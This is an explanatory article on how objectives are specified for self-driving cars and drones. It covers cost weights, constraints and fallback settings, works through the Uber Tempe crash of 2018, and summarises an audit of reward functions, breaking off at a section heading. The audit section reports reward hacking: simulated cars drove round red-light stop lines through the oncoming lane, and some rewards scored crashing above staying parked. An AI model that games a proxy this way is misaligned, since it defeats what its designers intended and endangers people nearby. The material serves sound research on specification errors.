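# Specifying objectives for vehicles and drones that operate near people

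## What an objective is for a machine that moves among people

An objective is the standard a machine uses to choose one action over another. It may be a score to raise, a limit to stay within, a rule, or a ranking of several rules. Self-driving cars and drones need objectives because nobody can plan a response to every situation in advance. Somebody has to define a good trip or flight and let the machine find actions that fit the definition. An error in that definition can injure a rider or a bystander, meaning someone nearby who did not choose to use the machine.

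These machines already share ordinary streets with people, and riders in some of them cannot take over the driving. Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, reported that Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years.

### Who does the driving

Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, calls a system semi-autonomous if it can operate by itself under some conditions but may need a person's help to reach its goals. A robot vacuum cleaner stuck in a corner and a Mars rover waiting for instructions both fit the definition. Among cars and drones, the definition covers any machine that chooses some of its own actions while a person supervises, advises or can take over. The operator is the person or company the machine acts for.

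For road vehicles the usual scale is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). The important division is between levels 2 and 3. Assembly's *SAE revises levels of vehicle automation* explains that levels 1 and 2 are "driver support", meaning the car may hold its speed and its lane, but the human at the wheel is still driving and has to watch the road. From level 3 up, the system drives, though at level 3 a "fallback-ready user" must be able to take the wheel on request.

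Companies that test a more automated car often put a safety driver in the seat to watch and intervene. California required one for Google's early self-driving car. Once that person leaves the vehicle, usually only remote assistance remains. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines the term to exclude driving, fallback when something fails, and urgent safety interventions. A remote assistant may still give the car a revised goal. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff send recommendations that the car may accept or reject, according to UA.News' *Pięć kolizji robotaksówek Tesli podczas zdalnego sterowania*. Tesla's staff can drive its robotaxis remotely, and the same report counts five collisions that happened while they were doing so.

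These arrangements differ in how long a machine can act on a bad objective before somebody intervenes. An attentive driver with a foot over the brake can overrule the car within about a second. An empty robotaxi acts on its objective until it stops or requests help.

### Scores, costs and constraints

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which software adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set it out for cars. A policy $\pi$ maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A trajectory $\tau$ is the full record of one trip: the situations the car passed through and what it did in each. A utility function $G$ gives every trajectory a single number, higher for better. The learner looks for the policy with the highest average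 utility,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)].$$

A reward function $R$ instead assigns a number to each time step, and in the simplest case $G(\tau)$ is the sum of these numbers over a trip. Engineers who write planning software usually prefer a cost function, which is a reward function with its sign reversed.

Take a car with this utility function:

$$G = a \times \text{progress} - b \times \text{jerk} - c \times \text{collisions}.$$

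Progress is the distance covered along the route, in metres. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which riders feel as lurching. Each measured quantity is called an attribute, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. Jerk is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something the operator wants, in this case a comfortable rider. A proxy can fail to match what it stands in for. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than a passenger would like, which briefly frightens the passenger even though the stop is safe.

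The weights determine how much of one goal the car will give up for another. Let $a$ be 1 per metre and $c$ be 10,000, which sounds prohibitive. Suppose the car can drop its rider here or edge ten metres further through a crowd to the door. Ignoring jerk, those ten metres are worth 10 points, so under this objective the car should continue as long as the chance of hitting somebody is below 10/10,000, or one in a thousand. Hardly anyone would accept that risk if it were described to them, and the person who chose 10,000 may never have thought about a crowd.

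Published systems have much the same structure. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) weights progress at 0.9, comfort at 0.15 and collisions at −1.5. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward, whose only penalties are for collisions and leaving the road, with a complex one that adds small terms for comfort, speed and position in the lane. The collision coefficient is 0.5 in the simple reward and 3.0 in the complex one. Such numbers mean little by themselves because they depend on the scale of the quantities they multiply. Some terms are more elaborate, as in *Mining the Long Tail* (2025), where the safety penalty grows with the square of the shortfall from a safe margin. Any car moving near the stop line of a red light also gets a large penalty, as a proxy for running the light.

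A constraint is a requirement that the machine may not trade against anything else. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, write the standard one in a logic of time:

$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\ \text{dist}(vehicle, obstacle) \ge d_{\min}.$$

The box means "at all times from now on", so the distance to the obstacle must never fall below $d_{\min}$, however heavily progress is weighted. Choosing $d_{\min}$ still takes judgement. If it is too large, the car cannot get down a narrow street, and if it is too small, the car passes very close to pedestrians.

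### Objectives in hand-written software

None of this depends on learning. Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, includes planners that engineers wrote by hand. Apollo's *QP-Spline-ST-Speed Optimizer* describes a planner that chooses a speed profile by minimising a cost within fixed bounds. A developer's post titled *Lattice Planner规划算法权重* reproduces another planner's default weights, which are 10 for travel along the road, 1 for jerk and 5 for collision. A second set of developer's notes, *Apollo Lattice Planner学习记录*, lists a separate check for collisions and road limits before that planner outputs its lowest-cost trajectory. The objective is the cost and the check together, so a reader who saw only that the collision weight is half the travel weight would misjudge it.

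Setting a threshold also sets an objective, even if nobody writes a utility function. Suppose a car brakes hard whenever its estimate $p$ of the probability of a collision exceeds some value $q$. Let $B$ be the harm from a hard stop, including the lurch and the risk from the car behind, and let $C$ be the harm from a collision. If braking would avert the collision, it is the better choice whenever $pC > B$, or $p > B/C$. An engineer who sets $q$ at 0.1 is therefore treating a collision as only ten times as bad as a hard stop. Learned systems can contain thresholds too. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design with one network for safety and another for speed, in which the safety network's choice stands unless its estimated value falls below a preset number. The designers ranked safety first, but that number determines how often the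 speed network's choice is used instead.

The least visible objectives are the fallback settings, which determine what the machine does when it can no longer continue its normal plan. The industry calls the state a car should end up in a "minimal risk condition". In January 2020 BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defined this as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. By June the definition had become a "stable, stopped condition" that the car enters to reduce the risk of a crash. The later wording replaces the outcome with a behaviour that usually brings it about, and a car that satisfies it may be standing in a live traffic lane. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found that the term can also mean either the state a given system can reach or the state it should reach, whatever its own limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records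 proposed guidance on international rules that specify when a car must fall back but leave the end state to the manufacturer. Under these rules, the car might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the highway or find a parking spot.

### Why physical danger makes the objective hard to write

The attributes have no common unit. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside the car. Even a single attribute can combine things that have no common unit. The penalties for breaking traffic law, for example, include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes jail. Leaving an attribute out still assigns it a weight, which is zero. The objective in the running example has no term for blocking a bicycle lane, so a car that maximises it will stop in one whenever that brings the car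 a metre closer to the door.

Traffic law supplies only some of the missing judgements, because it was written for people. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) cites the British rule that a driver who overtakes should return to the left promptly, but without cutting in on the other car. Learners spend hours with an instructor learning what that means. The new international rules, which UN News (2026) reported in June, require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose "no unreasonable risk". In the draft guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver" is a general concept, and manufacturers are expected to explain how they apply it. Manufacturers must therefore write much of the objective themselves.

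Many of the people a vehicle or drone puts at risk have no say in its objective. A rider can complain or switch to another service, but a cyclist forced into traffic by a stopped robotaxi is not a customer, and neither is someone standing under a falling drone. The usual statistics miss part of what happens to these people. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) cites an insurance institute's finding that Waymo's cars were involved in 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but points out that such counts leave out blocked bike lanes, obstructed emergency crews and passed school buses. An operator could improve its crash figure while making those other problems worse.

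Serious harm is also rare and irreversible. Engineers usually set weights by trying some, watching the result and adjusting; *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports arriving at reward values by "empirical fine-tuning", with a collision penalty large enough to dominate everything else. This corrects a jerky ride quickly, because every trip supplies evidence. But if a policy causes one grave injury in ten million kilometres, a team that watches it for 100,000 kilometres has about a 99 percent chance of seeing none, and would probably see none at double the injury rate either. Engineers can stage dangerous moments in simulation, but only the ones they think to include. *Driving is a Game* found that changing its reward weights had only a minor effect on a benchmark of hard scenarios. The design may be robust, or the benchmark may contain few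 moments in which progress and safety conflict sharply, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

On the road there is seldom time to pause for a person's decision, as software can in many other uses. Zilberstein cites research in which drivers who had not scanned across a curve some five to eight seconds before reaching it failed to slow down enough. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers roughly 70 to 110 metres in that time. A person who gets less warning is unlikely to understand the situation well enough to decide, and may respond late or wrongly even with more. The objective therefore has to specify in advance what the vehicle should do in any situation that unfolds faster.

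The designer also cannot always fall back on doing nothing, and every fallback setting involves a decision about who should bear the risk once the normal plan has failed. Zilberstein says a system is in a "live state" while it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and at a "dead end" once it cannot. When the Mars rover Curiosity has trouble, it enters a safe mode and waits for engineers on Earth, which works because a parked rover endangers nobody and can keep its battery charged. A hovering drone drains its battery, and an aeroplane cannot pause at all. A car can stop, but the risk may then pass to others, such as an ambulance stuck behind it or drivers swerving round it. Streetsblog USA reports that in July 2026 the US road-safety regulator warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

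### Telling a bad objective from other faults

When one of these machines hurts somebody, its objective is only one possible cause. Sogokon and colleagues relay a distinction between functional safety, which concerns failures of hardware and software, and nominal safety, which concerns the machine's decisions when everything works as built. Faulty objectives fall under nominal safety, but so do other causes of harm. To tell them apart, we can ask whether the machine would have done the same thing with perfect perception and perfect optimisation. Perfect perception means that it knows what is around it and has the right odds for what people will do next, but not that it can foresee what they will do. Perfect optimisation means that it takes whichever available action scores best on its stated objective. If the machine would still have done the harmful thing under both conditions, the fault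 is a specification error, which is a fault in the objective itself.

The car edging through a crowd could knock somebody down for several reasons. If its sensors never registered the person, perception failed. If they did, but the software overestimated the chance that the person would step back, prediction failed. A learned policy may also have been badly trained, so that it rolls forward even where its own reward function favours stopping. But if the car detected the person, correctly estimated the risk at one in two thousand, and went ahead because its objective gave ten metres of progress more weight than that risk, the fault is in the objective, and better sensors and training would not fix it. Supervision is a separate question, because a safety driver who looks away can let any of these faults lead to an injury without having caused the fault.

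Companies seldom publish the objectives they give their machines, so outsiders have to infer them from behaviour, and different faults can produce the same behaviour. Knox and colleagues audited published reward functions for self-driving cars and found that most of the papers they examined closely did not score the trained car on the reward it had learned from. This makes it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor learning.

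Thresholds are the hardest case for the test. Engineers with unreliable sensors may set $q$ high so that the car does not brake for every drifting plastic bag. With perfect sensors, the same car would stop for a pedestrian in time, which suggests that perception is at fault. But the engineers knew the sensors were poor and decided how many missed people to accept for a smoother ride. In such a case, we also need to ask whether the setting was defensible given the sensors the car had. This question arises for the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

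## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: braking weighed against false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own sensors and software, and the software was driving while a safety driver sat at the wheel. According to Business Insider, this was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian.

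The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its investigators obtained the car's logs and braking rules, so this is a rare case where outsiders can work out part of the objective a company gave its machine.

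### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, where the limit was 45. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left, at a point with no crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

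| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
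| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software used the labels to predict where an object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object ("other") would stay where it was. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the next lane.

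At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software labelled Herzberg a stationary object and planned to steer to the right of her. At 1.2 seconds it labelled her a bicycle heading into the car's path, and the steering plan no longer worked. The software registered an emergency only at that point, and it held back any braking in response for the next second. It then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had slowed by about 5 mph on the approach, but only because of a right turn planned further on.

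### Uber's rules for an emergency

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a jerk (the rate at which braking increases) above 5 m/s³. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake harder than that limit, averaging 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. At the jerk limit, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and this one had 1.2 seconds left before impact.

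When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the car as alerting its driver at the start of that second, but the NTSB found that it gave no alert until the second was over.

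If the danger remained, the software worked out whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded the alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a crash less severe. The car cannot have been allowed to brake hard often. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision at the start of the one-second wait, it normally still could not at the end, when the car was some 19 metres closer, unless the other party had moved or the hazard had turned out to be a false alarm.

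### The price of a false alarm

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that does not exist and makes the car perform an extreme manoeuvre. The worry was reasonable, since several engineers told Business Insider that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for solid obstacles and stopped the car. An Uber spokesperson said the car stopped only for actual branches.

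The braking rule in the previous section, $p > B/C$, charged for a hard stop even when the hazard was real. To charge only for false alarms, let $p$ be the probability that a detected hazard is real, $F$ the cost of braking hard for nothing, and $H$ the cost of a collision. If braking again averts any real collision, its expected cost is $(1-p)F$, against $pH$ for carrying on, so the car should brake whenever

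$$p > \frac{F}{F+H}.$$

With $F = 1$ and $H = 10{,}000$, the threshold is 1 in 10,001. A car that followed this rule would brake hard for a one-in-ten-thousand chance of hitting somebody. Among hazards at the threshold, it would make about 10,000 needless stops for every necessary one. If its software produced many doubtful detections, the car might be close to undrivable.

A needless stop can also hurt people, so $F$ includes more than discomfort. When NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed an investigation of the robotaxi company Cruise, it listed 7,632 incidents of hard braking, including 10 crashes and 4 injuries. Some of those stops were justified, so the total doesn't show how often the cars braked needlessly. But according to a recall filing with NHTSA, Cruise's cars could brake for a risk they had wrongly perceived ahead, and unexpected braking may cause a driver following closely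 to hit the car from behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The investigators did not record how many of those 25 followed a hard stop.

If a needless stop is a hundred times worse than assumed above ($F = 100$), the threshold is still only about 1 percent.

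Uber's rule had no such threshold. Once an emergency began, the car withheld braking for the full second, however likely the hazard was to be real. By this formula alone, withholding braking at $p = 0.99$ would be justified only if a false alarm were at least 99 times as bad as hitting somebody. Probably no one at Uber believed that, and they were counting on the safety driver to brake.

Uber may also have considered passenger comfort. CityLab (2018) cites a BuzzFeed report that Uber internally tracked "bad experiences", in which a car braked too hard, jerked forcefully or did something else that might startle a passenger. In one week of March 2017, its cars averaged two miles between bad experiences. This measure is a flawed proxy for a good ride because a hard stop for a pedestrian counts against the car just as much as a hard stop for a shadow.

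Business Insider reported that in November 2017 an Uber product manager asked for no more than one bad experience per ride at a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They cited safety, saying such manoeuvres carried "real-world risk" if neither the safety driver nor other drivers were paying attention. An employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites two more anonymous sources, who told another outlet that Uber had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. The timing suggests that comfort may have influenced the engineers' decision, but they gave a different reason and the NTSB did not name comfort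 as a motive, so it is unclear how much comfort mattered.

### The safety driver as the braking plan

Counting on a driver changes the formula. Let $d$ be the probability that the driver steps in soon enough when a hazard is real. Carrying on now has an expected cost of $p(1-d)H$, and the car should brake for itself when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+(1-d)H}.$$

Suppose again that $F = 1$ and $H = 10{,}000$. If the driver is certain to step in, the car never needs to brake hard on its own. If the driver succeeds 999 times in 1,000, the car should brake whenever $p$ is above about 9 percent. Waiting until $p = 0.99$ would be justified only if the driver failed less than about once in a million real emergencies. Uber had in effect relied on a person instead of an automatic response, so the design was only as good as Uber's estimate of $d$.

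The driver in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she was looking down towards where she kept the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Had she reacted perfectly whenever her eyes were up, $d$ would have been about 0.66, and the threshold would have been about one in 3,400. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

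An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start braking. She would have had to rely on her own view of the road and act before the software registered any emergency. The one-second action suppression added very little to her chances, because it came without a warning and ended 0.2 seconds before the impact.

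Uber's instructions made the driver's job harder. Uber told drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but expected them to intervene only if a collision was imminent. A driver who follows that rule gives the car time to deal with an obstacle by itself, and by the time it is clear that the car will not brake, there may be too little road left to stop.

Uber had also weakened this safeguard while relying on it more. In September and October 2017, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Weeks later, according to Business Insider, the engineers sent their email about emergency manoeuvres. Supervisors rarely checked video from the driver-facing cameras, even though Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

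People are poor at watching a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as the machine improves. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and cites studies of it in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring. The Tempe driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Formal arguments for machines that defer to people also depend on the person having useful information when deciding, and a driver looking at a phone has almost none.

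In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, nonetheless argues that the primary fault lay in the lack of a good safety driver and a good protocol for one, since every prototype will make dangerous mistakes. That seems right about test programmes in general, but it leaves open what a car should do when the driver fails, which is the only time its emergency rule makes any difference.

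### What braking could have changed

From the recorded speeds, the car covered about 22.3 metres in its last 1.2 seconds. A car that starts at speed $v_0$ and brakes steadily at $a$ over a distance $s$ has a final speed given by

$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2as.$$

The car's initial speed $v_0$ was 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s). With $a = 7$ m/s², it reaches Herzberg at 7.8 m/s (about 17 mph). Under Uber's jerk limit, the braking must build up gradually, so the speed after $t$ seconds is $v_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}(5)t^2$. The car covers the 22.3 metres in 1.23 seconds and arrives at 15.5 m/s (about 35 mph). The same arithmetic gives the other cases.

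| Response to the emergency | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| One-second wait, then 7 m/s² at once | about 37 mph |
| No wait, 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| No wait, 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ (Uber's later setting) | about 23 mph |
| No wait, 7 m/s² at once | about 17 mph |
| No wait, 9 m/s² at once | stops about 1.5 metres short |

Action suppression attracted most of the criticism, but removing it alone would have lowered the impact speed by only about 4 mph, and removing the jerk limit alone by about 2 mph. Removing both would have lowered it by more than 20 mph, and the car would have hit her with about a fifth of the energy it actually had. A reviewer who examined these settings one at a time would not have seen their combined effect.

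These figures assume that the brakes respond instantly and that the pedestrian is hit at the same spot. They also ignore the slowdown for the turn. If the braking builds up from that slowdown instead of from zero, the 35 mph becomes about 31 mph. Braking at a steady 7 m/s² would also have made the car arrive about 0.4 seconds later, enough time for the pedestrian to walk roughly another half-metre.

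The NTSB gave no estimate of its own for Uber's brakes, but it reported Volvo's simulation of the SUV's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo modelled 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was not a neutral party. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, later staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

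Uber switched the Volvo system off because the Volvo radar used the same frequencies as Uber's own, and because the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems. But Uber did not replace everything the Volvo system could do, so its test vehicle had worse emergency braking than the same car sold to an ordinary buyer.

### How much of this was perception?

With perfect perception and prediction, the car could have stopped for Herzberg by braking at less than 2 m/s² from the moment it detected her. That is ordinary braking, so the emergency rules would never have applied. By the test in the previous section, then, the failure began in perception and prediction.

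Part of the problem was a foreseeable gap in the design. The NTSB found that the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their measured movement, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its drivers trained for jaywalkers and told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

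But better perception would not have fixed the emergency rules. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 1.2 seconds ahead of the car, even perfect sensors cannot detect the child sooner. Under these rules, the software would identify the child at once, predict the path correctly, wait for one second, and then slow gently because it could no longer avoid the collision. That is a specification error by the same test. In Tempe, too, the software had the essential facts right for the last 1.2 seconds, since it mislabeled Herzberg but correctly predicted that the car was going to hit her.

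Uber could fairly defend the one-second wait by saying that it wrote the rules for the sensors it had, and that some hesitation is sensible when sensors are poor. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still under development. The defence is much weaker for what happened after the wait. By then the software had checked the hazard and found it still there, so a false alarm was less likely, yet the rule now excluded hard braking altogether. It did not account for the fact that a slower crash does less harm.

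The emergency therefore arose from a failure of perception, and the car did almost nothing about it because of its objective. Better perception would have prevented this crash. Even without it, a corrected objective might have saved Herzberg's life, though that depends on which limits Uber would have been willing to lift.

### The official cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against driver complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. They also included Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

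The NTSB mentions the braking rules in its findings but not in its statement of cause. It found that programming the car not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. Visual Expert, a site on human factors, criticises the board for leaving the driving system out of the contributing factors, and points out that the one-second delay was a deliberate feature. The criticism has some merit. The phrase "inadequate risk assessment" in the statement of cause describes how Uber came to choose bad rules, but someone who read only the statement would not learn that the rules existed.

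Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, and allowed the car to brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it accounted for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Uber also put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

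Uber reported that dropping action suppression had not led to more false alarms. But by then the cars were slower and the software was better, so this does not establish that the old software could have done without the delay at 45 mph.

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, the company reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. The replay tested the improved perception and prediction but not the new braking rules, because with that much warning the car faced no emergency.

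Another developer has since acquired the Uber unit. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the board's safety recommendation to the company as closed in April 2024. The board had also asked NHTSA to require a safety report from every developer before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those reports. The document lists no closing date for either request.

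## An audit of reward functions for self-driving cars

Uber's braking rules became public after a fatal crash because a federal agency had the power to request them. Academic researchers usually publish at least part of the reward function they train a car on, so outsiders can check it without a crash investigation. Knox and colleagues, most of whom worked at the car-parts maker Bosch, checked the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They released the audit in 2021, and a journal version followed in 2023.

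The auditors reviewed 19 papers, including every relevant one they found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue and several from respected driving venues. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study and wrote to the researchers for details the papers left out. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, the events that end a trip, the length of a time step and the discount factor (a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight).

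The audit determines which trips a reward function scores highest, not how well any car learned to drive, so any faults it finds are specification errors.

### The eight checks

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a definite fault. Knox and colleagues treat failures of the last four as warnings.

| Check | Example of a failure in driving |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver |
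| 2. Wrong ordering of trips | A trip that ends in a crash outscores staying parked |
| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | Driving outscores parking even with a crash every kilometre |
| 4. Learnable loophole | The car drives in circles to collect points for progress |
| 5. Missing attribute | No term covers comfort, so the car lurches |
| 6. Redundant attributes | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both charge for the same dent |
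| 7. Trial-and-error design | Engineers adjust the weights until one particular learner drives well |
| 8. Incomplete description | A paper omits the time step, so readers cannot tell how fast the rewards add up |

Designers often discover loopholes and missing attributes only after training. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe one of each in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and penalised them for crossing a stop line while its light was red. Each line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove round it through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre made up about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the proxy by behaving in ways its designers didn't want. Stronger learners tend to find more of these behaviours.

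The missing attribute was a term for stopping at stop signs. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the team left the term out because yield signs are much more common there. When they tested the cars in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator that penalises running a stop sign, violations were common. In 62 percent of the 117 violations they watched, the car had nobody to yield to, but in 14 percent it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

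*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, but criticizes these checks as hard to apply by hand. That criticism is fair for the loophole check, since nobody can list every odd thing a car might do in traffic, but comparing how a reward function scores a crash and staying parked takes only arithmetic.

### Reward shaping

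A car that starts out driving at random will almost never reach its destination, so it learns very little at first from a reward for arriving. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it, and thought two more arguably did. The rewarded behaviours included staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping the wheel straight and not changing lanes.

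These habits are all sensible but sometimes wrong, and a learner that optimises hard will keep collecting the reward for a hint when it should stop. Jaritz and colleagues, who developed one of the audited systems to drive a car in a racing game, reported that it missed the best racing line partly because they rewarded it for staying in the middle of the track. Eight of the 13 papers that used shaping were among the ten that the audit studied closely. None of the eight separated the hints from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

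There is a safe way to give hints, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that says how promising each situation is. When the car moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a trip from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the intermediate terms cancel:

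$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero wherever a trip can end, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the car started. This shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

If the potential $\Phi$ is the number of kilometres covered along the route and there is no discounting, the car gains a point for each kilometre, which helps it learn. It loses those points if it circles back. If it crashes after 5 km, the trip ends, the potential drops to zero and the car loses all five points. Under an ordinary progress reward, the car keeps them, which explains much of what the audit found next.

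### Crashing halfway against staying parked

Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everybody would choose staying parked over a certain crash. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth task, a collision appeared impossible), and seven of the nine scored the trip with the crash higher. One of the seven belongs to the racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply, so six of eight may be a fairer count.

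The size of the error is easiest to see in CIRL, a system that Liang and colleagues published in 2018. At each time step the car earned points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour, and it lost 100 points for hitting another vehicle. There were ten time steps in a second, so at 60 km/h the car earned 600 points a second. Even with another 1,000 points deducted for a second spent in the opposite lane, the total penalty for a crash was less than the car earned in two seconds of driving. On a 1 km route, a car that crashed this way at the halfway point scored 16,900, while one that stayed parked scored 0. The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA had a similar problem. Its reward function gave one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for completely wrecking the car.

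The audit had to assume route lengths and speeds for several of these papers, and it ignored discounting, although most of the systems used a discount factor of 0.99. Longer or shorter routes would change little when two seconds of driving earns enough reward to offset a crash. Discounting often makes the problem worse because it shrinks the penalties for later crashes. At ten steps a second, a factor of 0.99 reduces the penalty for a crash 30 seconds away to about 5 percent of its stated value.

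### Indifference points

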